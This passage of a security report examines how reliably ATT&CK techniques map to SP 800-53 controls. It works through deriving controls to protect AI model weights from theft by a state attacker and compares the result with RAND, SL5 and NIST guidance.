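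Wrong pairs in the key cause the opposite problem. Suppose a control helps against ten techniques, but the key lists only six of them, plus two that don't belong. A perfect program would suggest the right ten. Its precision would be 60 percent, because six of its ten suggestions are in the key, and its recall would be 75 percent, because it found six of the key's eight pairs. A program that had learned to imitate the key, including its mistakes, would score 100 percent on both.

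A fairer test would mix pairs from the Center with pairs from a program, hide the source of each, and ask several analysts to judge them. This would measure the quality of both tables and how often the analysts agree with each other, a figure that is still missing.

### Four routes to one supply chain mapping

Williams's group instead used disagreement to filter its data. It needed a mapping from ATT&CK to P-SSCRM to find out which tasks would have helped against three attacks. In SolarWinds, the attackers inserted malware into a company's software while it was being built. In Log4j, they exploited a flaw in a logging library that thousands of organizations used. In XZ Utils, an attacker spent more than two years becoming a trusted maintainer of a compression tool and then added a backdoor.

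There are 14,819 possible pairs of a technique and a task. The researchers searched them in four ways:

- They chained published tables together, which gave 2,534 pairs. One chain runs from Unsecured Credentials to SA-15 in SP 800-53, then to NIST's guidance on secure software development, and then to P-SSCRM's task on automated security scanning.
- They asked a language model, GPT-4o-mini, about one pair at a time, which gave 2,259.
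- They matched P-SSCRM's tasks to ATT&CK's mitigations and followed ATT&CK's links to techniques, which gave 548.
- They read 106 reports on the three attacks and noted what defenders had done or recommended, which gave 296.

Together the four strategies produced 4,366 different pairs. The researchers kept only the 235 pairs (5 percent) that at least three strategies had found. Based on the published totals, at least three-quarters of the pairs came from only one strategy. In a slightly later version of the data, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for more than two mappers, was 0.1. *Your ATs to Ts* calls this slight agreement.

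The figure is low partly because the strategies found very different numbers of pairs. A pair can't reach three votes without support from the mitigations or the reports, and these found only 844 pairs between them, so most of the 4,366 could not have reached three. Still, using only the language model would have produced a very different table from using only the reports.

Three votes are also weaker evidence than they appear. The chain through SP 800-53 uses the Center's mapping, which started from ATT&CK's mitigations. If the chain and the mitigation strategy agree on a pair, their agreement may come from the same judgment by MITRE.

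Errors also compound when mappings are joined in long chains. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, measured this for a popular chain of tables that links individual software flaws to types of weakness, then to patterns of attack, and then to ATT&CK techniques. The chain assigned one obscure technique, Path Interception by PATH Environment Variable, to 53 percent of the flaws that received any technique. It also mapped a flaw in a website's handling of scripts to techniques for hijacking how an operating system loads programs.

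By requiring agreement between strategies, the strict filter removes a lot of this noise and makes the remaining pairs more credible, but it also removes good pairs. In the resulting mapping, Brute Force has only one task, role-based access control. P-SSCRM also has a task for multi-factor authentication, which ATT&CK recommends against Brute Force, but that pair didn't get three votes.

The two researchers compared the language model's answers with their own judgments of the 150 random pairs and found that 82 percent matched. They had tried three models and chose GPT-4o-mini partly because it cost 3 percent as much as the others. But the two items in a random pair are usually unrelated. If the researchers accepted one pair in ten, a model that always answered no would match 90 percent of their judgments. Readers therefore can't interpret the 82 percent without knowing how many pairs the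 researchers accepted, which the paper doesn't report.

*Closing the Chain* uses the mapping to score each task, multiplying the number of attacks it applies to by the number of techniques it mitigates. Role-based access control scores highest with 90 (three attacks, 30 techniques), followed by system monitoring with 87 and boundary protection with 75. Multi-factor authentication scores four. Broadly worded measures rank highest, as they did in the group's ranking of SP 800-53 controls.

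The researchers required only two votes, instead of three, for the fifth-ranked task, scanning tools for development and production environments. They had added this task to P-SSCRM themselves after finding it in the reports, so no published table could lead to it.

### How missed techniques become missed controls

A mapping also depends on the list of techniques it starts from. Analysts usually take that list from written reports about an attack, and many would like to automate the extraction. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) tested how errors in automated extraction affect the resulting controls.

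The researchers used 90 of the reports on SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils, leaving out those that stated technique numbers in the text. Human researchers had already found 82 techniques in these reports. The study tested 29 extraction methods of three types: rules that look for telling phrases, classifiers that assign techniques to sentences, and a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, with various prompts and extra training. For each attack, the researchers pooled the techniques from all reports and looked up the corresponding P-SSCRM tasks.

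The table shows how many tasks each type missed. It uses one of the best methods of each type.

| | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | Log4j |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that the human-made technique list leads to | 35 | 32 | 38 |
| Missed by the rules | 19 | 21 | 33 |
| Missed by a classifier | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Missed by the language model with relevant ATT&CK entries in its prompt | 8 | 8 | 11 |

The language model did far better than the others but still missed about a quarter of the tasks. Haque and colleagues conclude that errors grow from one step to the next, because missing about 10 percent of the techniques led to missing 23 percent of the tasks.

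Some growth is possible because a few techniques are mapped to many tasks. In the group's current mapping, Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) has 21 tasks. Seven of them are mapped to no other technique, including the use of software bills of materials, which list a program's components. A method that found every technique in SolarWinds except T1195 would miss seven of the 35 tasks, or 20 percent.

Most misses do much less damage. Suppose a program reports Forge Web Credentials, in which an attacker creates fake login tokens, when the attacker used stolen ones. The correct technique leads to four tasks, and the wrong one leads to three of them. A task such as system monitoring is almost impossible to lose, because dozens of techniques lead to it. If a program missed each technique with probability q, independently of the others, the probability of missing a task that k techniques lead to would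 be qᵏ. For q = 0.2, that is 20 percent for one technique and 0.8 percent for three.

The apparent jump from 10 percent of techniques missed to 23 percent of tasks lost may not be real. The study reports recall for the language model of 75 percent on SolarWinds, 85 percent on XZ Utils and 87 percent on Log4j. The 23 percent comes from SolarWinds, where the model missed about 25 percent of the techniques. A real jump would mean that the model tended to miss the techniques that matter most for the task list, because qᵏ is never larger than q, so random misses should on average lose no larger a share of tasks than of techniques.

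The data also don't fit the study's claim that all 29 methods consistently missed six tasks, including role-based access control, system monitoring and boundary protection. The study reports that all the classifiers and all the language model setups wrongly predicted Exploit Public-Facing Application (T1190), which the group's mapping links to all three of these tasks. Any method that predicts T1190 therefore identifies the three tasks, even if the prediction is wrong.

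This also shows a weakness in the measure. A wrong technique can lead to a right task, and the table doesn't penalize unnecessary tasks, although the paper's formula for coverage does. The current mapping uses only 43 tasks. An organization that adopted all of them without reading any reports would miss none, but it would adopt eight unnecessary tasks for SolarWinds, 11 for XZ Utils and five for Log4j. Extraction therefore hardly matters to an organization that can adopt all 43 tasks, but it matters much more to one that has to choose ten.

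The study recommends pooling several reports on the same attack, and most methods stopped improving after five to 15 reports. That range is optimistic because the researchers added the most useful reports first, which they identified by comparing the output with the right answers. An analyst working on a new attack doesn't have those answers, but can more easily use the finding that long, technical reports helped most.

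### Larger language models

Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024. Radaideh and Khreis tested a newer model, Gemma-4 26B, on the closely related task of linking software flaws to techniques. They gave it a description of each flaw and a list of 214 techniques. Its first suggestion was correct for 52 percent of 419 flaws, compared with 13 percent for the best text-matching model.

In July 2026, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response center, compared a larger open model, Qwen3.5 122B, with the Center's analysts on 121 flaws. Of the techniques the model listed, 43 percent were also on the analysts' lists, and it found 36 percent of the techniques the analysts had chosen. These figures give an F1 score of 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect match. The score had been 0.47 on a first sample of 30 flaws, so small tests can overstate how well a model performs.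 Moving from a 35-billion-parameter model to this one raised the score on those 30 flaws by 0.13, while a more assertive prompt raised the smaller model's score by only 0.02.

The researchers then had the model label 984 more flaws and trained a small classifier on the results. The classifier didn't reliably improve, and it got worse at recognizing rare techniques. Adding about 250 flaws labeled by human analysts did improve it, so at this level of agreement the model's labels could not replace expert ones.

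None of these experiments used the strongest models available in late 2026, so they don't show how well such a model would map SP 800-53. It is also unclear what score to expect from one. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy write that 0.39 is within the usual range for two human analysts on this task, but they cite no figure. If they are right, a second analyst from the Center might not have done better than the model, but if analysts normally reach 0.8, the model is far behind them.

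## Deriving controls against the theft of model weights: a worked example

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, and can often undo the safeguards the developer trained into it. To protect them, an AI developer can use the Center's SP 800-53 mapping in the ordinary way, by picking the ATT&CK techniques a thief would probably use, looking up the controls for each, and combining the lists.

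### The asset, the attacker and the techniques

Suppose that a developer keeps its best model in rented cloud storage, with further copies on the servers that run it. The model has a trillion parameters at two bytes each, so a full copy takes up two terabytes. The attacker is a foreign intelligence service that wants a copy. It has skilled staff, plenty of money and years to spend, and it might recruit an employee. It has no wish to destroy anything, so the developer's security engineer can ignore techniques for wiping or encrypting data. The engineer picks these eight:

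| Technique | Why it matters here |
|---|---|
| Supply Chain Compromise (T1195) | Training and running a model depend on a lot of outside software, which an attacker could tamper with |
| Valid Accounts (T1078) | With a stolen login, an attacker looks like an employee |
| Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | Research code and configuration files may contain passwords or keys |
| OS Credential Dumping (T1003) | One compromised machine can give away logins for others |
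| Data from Information Repositories (T1213) | Wikis, chats and code repositories can show where the weights are and who has access |
| Data from Cloud Storage (T1530) | The main copy of the weights is there |
| Data Transfer Size Limits (T1030) | Two terabytes is a lot to send out, so a thief may split it up to avoid alarms |
| Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567) | Firewalls often already allow traffic to popular web services |

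Some evidence supports these choices. MITRE's *Unsecured Credentials* (2020) lists a recent AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems among its examples. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1078.004 Cloud Accounts* warns that attackers can use accounts with too many privileges to collect sensitive data from online storage. But these eight are a small selection from the 706 techniques and sub-techniques in ATT&CK v20, and another engineer would probably choose differently. Version 20 also added AI-focused techniques, which the engineer can't look up in the latest NIST mapping because it is two years older.

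### Looking up the controls

That mapping uses ATT&CK v16.1 and is the source for three of the lists below, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1530 Data from Cloud Storage*, *T1213 Data from Information Repositories* and *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise*. The other three, *T1567 Exfiltration Over Web Service* and two entries in the Center's general list, are from v14.1. The lists used here for Valid Accounts and Unsecured Credentials are much older, so those two techniques are added to the calculation separately, further down.

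| Technique | Version | Controls | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1195 | 16.1 | 22 | AC-2, AC-3, AC-6, CA-2, CA-7, CM-2, CM-3, CM-5, CM-6, CM-7, CM-8, CM-11, RA-5, RA-10, SA-22, SI-2, SI-3, SI-4, SI-7, SR-4, SR-5, SR-11 |
| T1003 | 14.1 | 22 | AC-2, AC-3, AC-4, AC-5, AC-6, AC-16, CA-7, CM-2, CM-5, CM-6, CM-7, CP-9, IA-2, IA-4, IA-5, SC-28, SC-39, SI-2, SI-3, SI-4, SI-7, SI-12 |
| T1213 | 16.1 | 24 | AC-2, AC-3, AC-4, AC-5, AC-6, AC-16, AC-17, AC-21, AC-23, CA-7, CM-2, CM-3, CM-5, CM-6, CM-7, CM-8, IA-2, IA-4, IA-8, RA-5, SC-28, SC-37, SI-4, SI-7 |
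| T1530 | 16.1 | 32 | AC-2, AC-3, AC-4, AC-5, AC-6, AC-7, AC-16, AC-17, AC-18, AC-19, AC-20, CA-7, CM-2, CM-5, CM-6, CM-7, CM-8, IA-2, IA-3, IA-4, IA-5, IA-6, IA-8, RA-5, SC-4, SC-7, SC-28, SI-4, SI-7, SI-10, SI-12, SI-15 |
| T1030 | 14.1 | 7 | AC-4, CA-7, CM-2, CM-6, SC-7, SI-3, SI-4 |
| T1567 | 14.1 | 17 | AC-2, AC-3, AC-4, AC-6, AC-16, AC-20, AC-23, CA-3, CA-7, SA-8, SA-9, SC-7, SC-28, SC-31, SI-3, SI-4, SR-4 |

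The table has 124 pairs. Because the lists overlap so much, their union is only 51 different controls. (The v16.1 lists for T1530 and T1213 both include CM-2 twice, and it counts once here.)

Mixing two versions probably does little harm. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's v14.1 list for T1530 has the same 32 controls plus CA-8, Penetration Testing. For T1003, the Secure Controls Framework's translation of the v16.1 mapping has a counterpart for each of the 22 controls in the v14.1 list.

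### A small covering set

One control is enough to cover all six techniques. SI-4 (System Monitoring) appears in every list, and so does CA-7 (Continuous Monitoring).

If the engineer rules out both monitoring controls, at least two controls are needed. AC-3 (Access Enforcement) covers every technique except Data Transfer Size Limits, which SC-7 (Boundary Protection) covers. A stricter engineer might require two controls for each technique. AC-3, AC-4 (Information Flow Enforcement) and CM-2 (Baseline Configuration) together meet that requirement without SI-4 or CA-7.

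These three controls are not enough to defend the weights against an intelligence service. All three are in NIST's Moderate baseline, so any federal system at that level already has them. The full list of 51 is therefore a better starting point, but it is so long that an engineer can't tell from it which controls to implement first.

### Comparison with the High baseline

A stolen copy can't be recalled, so the developer would rate the harm from lost confidentiality as high, which puts the system in the High baseline. The table sorts the 51 controls by baseline, using Open Security Architecture's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5 Control Catalogue* and, for the SC family, SP 800-53B.

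| Baselines | Number | Derived controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low, Moderate and High | 34 | AC-2, AC-3, AC-7, AC-17, AC-18, AC-19, AC-20, CA-2, CA-3, CA-7, CM-2, CM-5, CM-6, CM-7, CM-8, CM-11, CP-9, IA-2, IA-4, IA-5, IA-6, IA-8, RA-5, SA-8, SA-9, SA-22, SC-7, SC-39, SI-2, SI-3, SI-4, SI-12, SR-5, SR-11 |
| Moderate and High | 10 | AC-4, AC-5, AC-6, AC-21, CM-3, IA-3, SC-4, SC-28, SI-7, SI-10 |
| High only | 0 | |
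| None | 7 | AC-16, AC-23, RA-10, SC-31, SC-37, SI-15, SR-4 |

The Moderate and High baselines include the same 44 of the 51 controls, or 86 percent, so the derivation gives the developer no reason to prefer High. This is mostly because the mapping has no control enhancements, and only 11 of the 83 entries that High adds to Moderate are base controls.

Some of the missing enhancements are directly relevant, including AC-2(12) and AC-4(4), which myctrl.tools lists in High but not in Moderate. AC-2(12) requires monitoring accounts for unusual use, which would help to catch someone using a stolen login. AC-4(4) is meant to stop encrypted data from bypassing information flow controls. That matters for Exfiltration Over Web Service because, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense points out, web services commonly encrypt their traffic.

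The derivation does add seven controls to High, but they are not equally useful:

- AC-16, Security and Privacy Attributes, attaches labels to data. If the weight files have a label, access rules and upload filters can recognize them.
- AC-23, Data Mining Protection, is for detecting and preventing bulk collection from data stores, such as an account that suddenly reads the whole company wiki.
- RA-10, Threat Hunting, has staff search for attackers who have already got past the other defenses. It may be the best of the seven against a patient attacker.
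- SR-4, Provenance, requires records of where components came from, which helps against tampered software. Its link to Exfiltration Over Web Service is harder to explain.
- SC-31, Covert Channel Analysis, looks for unintended ways of leaking data. Weights are so large that this is less urgent than it sounds. At one kilobyte per second, two terabytes would take 63 years.
- SC-37, Out-of-band Channels, requires a separate route for certain communications. The Center links it to T1213, presumably so that people responding to a break-in don't discuss it in a chat that the attacker can read. That is good practice, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying weights.
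- SI-15, Information Output Filtering, checks whether a program's output is what it should be. This can catch an attack that makes a database return too much, but a thief who downloads a weight file gets exactly the output that the storage service is supposed to give.

The engineer might reasonably adopt the first four and leave the other three for later. The mapping helped the engineer find candidates, but choosing among them took knowledge of the asset that the mapping doesn't contain.

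The derivation also left out most of the High baseline, producing only 44 of its 188 base controls. One of the missing controls is SC-12, which covers managing cryptographic keys. The derived list does include SC-28, which protects stored data and which most organizations meet with encryption. A developer that took the list as complete could therefore encrypt its weights but leave the key where a thief can find it.

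### Changing the technique list

Another engineer would choose different techniques, so the table below tests how much the result depends on that choice. Each row shows one change to the original six.

| Change | Controls lost | Controls gained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 51 |
| Drop Data from Cloud Storage | 8 | 0 | 43 |
| Drop Supply Chain Compromise | 6 | 0 | 45 |
| Drop Exfiltration Over Web Service | 4 | 0 | 47 |
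| Drop Data from Information Repositories | 2 | 0 | 49 |
| Drop OS Credential Dumping | 2 | 0 | 49 |
| Drop Data Transfer Size Limits | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| Add SSH (T1021.004), remote login to other machines | 0 | 0 | 51 |
| Add Data from Removable Media (T1025) | 0 | 5 | 56 |
| Add Valid Accounts | 0 | at least 2 | at least 53 |
| Replace Supply Chain Compromise with its sub-technique T1195.001 | 0 | 3 | 54 |

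Of the 51 controls, 22 each depend on a single technique and would drop out if it were removed. A developer that adopts the High baseline would implement 18 of these anyway. The other four are among the seven additions to that baseline. RA-10 depends on Supply Chain Compromise, SC-31 on Exfiltration Over Web Service, SC-37 on Data from Information Repositories and SI-15 on Data from Cloud Storage. The remaining three additions, AC-16, AC-23 and SR-4, would remain if any one technique were removed.

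RA-10 (threat hunting) shows how arbitrary the derived list of controls can be. Searching the network for hidden attackers is as useful against stolen logins as against tampered software, but RA-10 would not appear on the list if an engineer left out supply chain attacks.

The new controls for Valid Accounts come from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's v9.0 list. They are CA-8 and IA-12 (Identity Proofing), and both are in the High baseline. CA-8 is the only derived control that would be in High but not in Moderate, and even that is uncertain, given that it disappeared from the T1530 list between v14.1 and v16.1. (The old list also has PL-8, which is out of scope.)

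Adding Unsecured Credentials could lengthen the list of controls, since Rahman and Williams found 35 for it. It would also give some controls already on the list a second technique to support them. For instance, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1552 Unsecured Credentials Mappings* (v8.2) includes AC-18 and AC-19, which are now listed only because of cloud storage.

The last row of the table, *T1195.001 Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools*, describes the supply chain attack that an AI developer probably has most reason to fear. Its list adds three controls on how developers manage, test and build software (SA-10, SA-11 and SA-15) that the parent technique's list doesn't have. But it lacks seven of the parent's controls, including AC-3 and CM-2. The set of AC-3, AC-4 and CM-2, which covered every technique twice, doesn't cover this one at all.

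The long list is therefore fairly stable, but a small covering set can fail when the engineer replaces a technique with a more specific version of the same attack. This is another reason not to use the smallest set as a plan.

### What the list leaves undecided

Even a perfect list of base controls would leave the engineer with four kinds of decisions.

AC-3 requires a system to enforce the access rules the developer has approved. If those rules let 300 researchers download the weights, a system that allows all 300 to do so satisfies the control. The enhancement AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, requires two people to approve chosen actions, so one stolen login or one bribed researcher is no longer enough. SC-7 requires control over traffic at the system's boundary. One of its 26 enhancements, SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, requires the organization to stop data from leaving and to test whether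 it can. NIST put neither AC-3(2) nor SC-7(10) in any baseline, so the developer would miss both even if it combined the High baseline with the derived list.

Some controls leave values for the developer to set. SC-28 has a blank for the information that needs protection. A developer could list its customer records there, forget the weights and still pass an audit. SI-2 leaves open how quickly to install security updates, and RA-10 leaves open how often to hunt for intruders.

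The developer might limit outgoing data under SC-7(10), but a limit on each account gives less protection against a thief with several logins. At 10 gigabytes a day per account, a thief needs 200 days to send out two terabytes with one login, but only ten days with 20. The limit has to apply to the total across accounts, or at least the engineer has to add the accounts together when looking for unusual traffic.

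The developer has weights in storage, on training machines and on the servers that answer customers, and may also have them in backups and in copies that researchers made for an experiment. Strict access rules on the main storage don't protect a forgotten copy elsewhere. Encryption under SC-28 covers stored files, but a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

The developer also chooses where to draw the SC-7 boundary, which Open Security Architecture notes can be wider than a single system. If it surrounds the whole company, every company laptop is inside it with the weights. Drawing it around the rented servers may not be enough either. In its Google Cloud mapping, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense gives Google's firewall only a Partial grade for T1530, because the storage lies outside the private network that the firewall protects.

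It may also be unclear who is responsible for a control. Mendix's *SC-07 (10) System and Communications Protection*, the software company's compliance document for its own platform, assigns SC-7(10) to the customer. A developer that buys a platform with a long list of compliant controls should check who must carry out each one.

The mapping uses the word "mitigates" whoever the attacker is, so it doesn't show how strong a control needs to be. Passwords alone satisfy IA-2, and they might keep out an amateur but not an intelligence service. The Center's product grades don't settle this either. It grades Google's default storage encryption Significant against T1530. That encryption helps if someone steals a disk from Google, but it wouldn't slow down a thief with a stolen login, because the service decrypts files automatically for any account with permission to read them.

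The engineer judges a control's strength by asking what the attacker would do next. An intelligence service may know of software flaws that nobody has patched, and it can target many employees until one makes a mistake. A control that works only if every administrator is honest and every program is free of flaws is weak against such an attacker, however well the developer implements it.

### Threats outside the mapping's scope

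Some defenses can't appear on the derived list, whichever techniques the engineer picks, because the Center excluded their families. Several of them bear directly on weight theft:

| What the attacker might do | Relevant control | In the High baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Get an agent hired | PS-3, Personnel Screening | Yes |
| Walk out of the data center with a disk | PE-3, Physical Access Control | Yes |
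| Read signals that equipment gives off | PE-19, Information Leakage | No |
| Act slowly and leave traces only in the logs | AU-6, Audit Record Review, Analysis, and Reporting | Yes |
| Keep copying after the first alarm | IR-4, Incident Handling | Yes |
| Let the stolen weights appear online | AU-13, Monitoring for Information Disclosure | No |

The mapping excludes families that contain 62 of the High baseline's 188 base controls. It also excludes the remaining families' policy controls, which account for another 11. So it could never return 73 of the 188, or 39 percent.

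The derived list leaves out staff screening and building security. This is a particular problem here because the attacker might recruit an employee who is allowed to read the weights and so doesn't need to steal a password or exploit a flaw. The access limits and monitoring on the list would still help. The High baseline fills most of the gaps, but PE-19 and AU-13 are in neither the derived list nor the baseline, so an engineer would have to find them by reading the catalog.

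### From the list to a usable baseline

The Center doesn't claim that its mapping does the whole job. It says the mapping frees organizations to concentrate on "understanding how controls map to threats in their specific environment". For this developer, that would mean at least six further steps:

1. Adopt the High baseline and use the derived list only to add to it.
2. Find every copy of the weights and every way out of the places that hold them, including by hand.
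3. For each route, choose controls and enhancements that would stop or expose a thief at more than one point.
4. Fill in the values, working from the size of the weights and the time staff need to respond.
5. Add controls for employees, buildings, logs and incident response, and strengthen those already in the baseline where a state attacker could get past them.
6. Test the result, for instance by having a team try to get a dummy file of the same size out of the network.

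The product mappings from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense can help with the third step. For T1213, they list a Microsoft Sentinel search that can reveal unusual data collection from Azure's machine learning workspaces. This search is far more specific than SI-4, but it helps only developers that use Azure.

By the end, some of the requirements might look like this:

| Derived control | Invented requirement after the further steps |
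|---|---|
| AC-2, Account Management | The security team reviews everyone who can read the weights once a month and removes access on the day someone leaves |
| AC-3, Access Enforcement | Copying weights out of storage needs approval from two people in different teams, under AC-3(2) |
| SC-7, Boundary Protection | Storage and training servers can connect only to listed addresses and can send out at most 10 gigabytes a day in total; the team tests this every three months, under SC-7(10) |
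| SC-28, Protection of Information at Rest | All stored weights, including backups, are encrypted with keys that storage administrators can't use |

An auditor could check each of these, and an attacker would notice them. The 10-gigabyte limit wouldn't work for the servers that answer customers, since a popular service may send far more than that in ordinary replies. The engineer would need a different defense for those servers, such as making them send all replies through a separate machine that checks each reply's size and format. The mapping doesn't distinguish these servers from the others.

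## How the derived list compares with security guidance written for AI developers

The worked example derived 51 general controls from a general catalog of attacks. Other organizations have started from AI systems and asked how to protect the model weights from theft. One of them wrote its guidance as an SP 800-53 overlay, so the two lists can be compared entry by entry.

### RAND's security levels

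For *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at leading AI companies and government specialists. It compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, and found real cases of the great majority being used.

RAND drew on ATT&CK but didn't organize its list around it, because it wanted to focus on weight theft and avoid extra terminology. The list is much broader than the eight techniques in the worked example. Twelve of its 38 vectors involve physical access or people, such as an armed break-in, a bribe, or an agent who applies for a job. Five more are specific to AI, including model extraction, in which outsiders reconstruct a model by sending it many queries. The eight techniques cover at most one of these 17 vectors, tampering with machine learning software before the developer installs it.

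RAND also graded attackers by capability, which the Center's mapping doesn't do. It defined five categories of operation, and experts scored how feasible each attack vector is for each category, from 1 to 5. RAND then generally assigned each measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector that the measure addresses. Eight vectors are probably out of reach for the first three categories but not for states, so a company concerned only about criminals can address them later.

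| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically | Weights only on servers, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Hardened interfaces to the weights, approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
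| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

The intelligence service in the worked example belongs in the fourth or fifth category, where RAND's experts disagreed most. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must limit access to the weights to the low tens of people. RAND describes its feasibility scores as a "center of mass" of opinion, so its upper levels depend on judgment just as the Center's mapping does. But RAND reports where the judgments diverged, so a developer can see which measures to examine most skeptically.

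The security levels for model weights still apply. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends them to the techniques and know-how behind a model. It lists 44 attack vectors and sets out five parallel levels. These secrets are harder to protect than weights because a researcher can give one away in a short conversation, which no limit on network traffic would prevent.

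### An SP 800-53 overlay for the highest level

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be reached. Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, has since proposed a national effort to reach it (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with AI companies, has begun to write a standard, and Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) present the first draft in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They acknowledge senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, without implying that those people endorse every detail.

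The draft is a partial overlay with 43 entries. This is how they compare with the derived list:

| Relation to the derived list | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The same control is on the list | 5 | AC-4, IA-3, SC-7, SI-3, SR-11 |
| Only the base control of an enhancement is on the list | 12 | AC-3(2), SC-7(10), SI-7(15) |
| Neither is on the list | 26 | PS-3, PE-19(1), SC-49, SR-9 |

The overlap is small partly because Thiergart and colleagues included only requirements that take years to prepare and left most ordinary controls to existing baselines. The absence of AC-2 from their draft therefore isn't a disagreement with the mapping. Of the 26 entries in the last row, seven belong to the physical, personnel and program management families, which the Center excludes. Another, a supplier inventory, comes from NIST's supply chain guide and isn't in SP 800-53.

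Even the five shared controls require more in the overlay. SC-7 normally requires control over traffic at the boundary, but the overlay bans all connections to outside networks. SI-3 mostly means antivirus software elsewhere, but in the overlay it also covers poisoned training data. IA-3 is on the derived list only because of cloud storage. In the overlay, it requires AI chips to prove their identity cryptographically before they exchange data, which an engineer who saw "IA-3" on the derived list would be unlikely to think of.

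The overlay's version of SC-7(10), Prevent Exfiltration, is the clearest example of a measure designed around the asset. The systems that use the model weights sit in an isolated "weight enclave", and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, provided the weights are much larger than the model's legitimate output.

Thiergart and colleagues haven't settled on a figure for the limit. At about 13 kilobytes a second, stealing the two-terabyte model in the worked example would take five years. That rate allows roughly 2,000 words of English per second for all users together, which might be enough for a company's own researchers but would be far too little for a popular chatbot. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would seriously harm legitimate use. The draft is written mainly for a developer that uses its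 best model for its own research, and it suggests ways to save bandwidth, such as removing a model's reasoning text before its answer leaves the enclave.

### NIST's overlays

NIST has a similar project, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) until October 2026, when NIST replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence" following an executive order. The project is now called COSIS. NIST plans overlays for five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers.

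NIST has published something resembling a draft only for predictive AI. It is an annotated outline, released in January 2026, for organizations that use AI to forecast equipment failures or screen job applicants (NIST, 2026). NIST planned to release a full draft by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On October 20, 2026, the project's home page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the outline.

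Threats did drive the selection, though NIST didn't use ATT&CK. Its method has three steps:

1. Map the attacks in NIST's own taxonomy of attacks on AI, AI 100-2, to SP 800-53 controls.
2. Identify the controls that an organization should already have from the Moderate baseline.
3. Tailor the controls to the use case.

For each control it works out in detail, NIST lists the attacks the control is meant to address, so readers can check the reasoning. This resembles FedRAMP's use of ATT&CK, but without scores.

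The outline lists 59 controls and enhancements, some only as candidates. Of the 33 base controls, 18 are also on the derived list, including AC-6, CM-6 and SI-4. The Center's mapping could not have returned the 26 enhancements.

NIST's outline also includes SC-7(10), but NIST is mainly concerned with people who use a deployed model to extract information about it or its training data. It suggests that exfiltration may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary IT measures may be able to prevent it. That is nearly backwards for a company whose most valuable asset is a newly trained model. The Moderate baseline is also too low a starting point for such a company.

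The overlay for AI developers should fit better. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says it would link SP 800-53 to existing NIST guidance on developing generative AI securely, which identifies the model artifacts that most need protection. Until a draft appears, the SL5 overlay is the closest option for a developer worried about weight theft.

### ATLAS and the AI techniques in ATT&CK

MITRE has a separate catalog, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems. Like ATT&CK, it lists tactics, techniques and mitigations, and it has its own case studies. Since 2024 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense has helped expand it through the Secure AI project, whose participants include Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks.

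*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project phase ending with the April 2026 updates helped develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten mitigations and more than 20 case studies. Much of the new material concerns language models and AI agents. ATLAS has also moved to monthly releases, so a mapping based on it would go out of date faster than one based on ATT&CK.

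The Center doesn't appear to have published a mapping from ATLAS to SP 800-53, and Cunningham and Dotter don't mention plans for one. It could probably make one with its usual four steps, since ATLAS has mitigations that can link attacks to controls. For now, an engineer who finds a relevant attack in ATLAS can read the suggested mitigations but has to choose the controls by hand.

According to MITRE, version 20 of Enterprise ATT&CK added both "AI-focused" and "AI-enabled" techniques. The first presumably target AI systems and the second use AI as a tool. The release added no new Enterprise mitigations, so any mapping that starts from mitigations would have to find controls for the new techniques through the same 44 broad measures as before. Those may be good enough when the attack is really a theft of passwords, but they are unlikely to lead anyone to a limit on how fast data can leave an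 enclave.

### What AI developers do with ATT&CK

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities, has named ATT&CK as an aid to threat modeling. That is a much more limited use of ATT&CK than choosing controls from a mapping.

Anthropic has published more about using ATT&CK to study people who misuse its models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 actions and could assign every one to an ATT&CK category.

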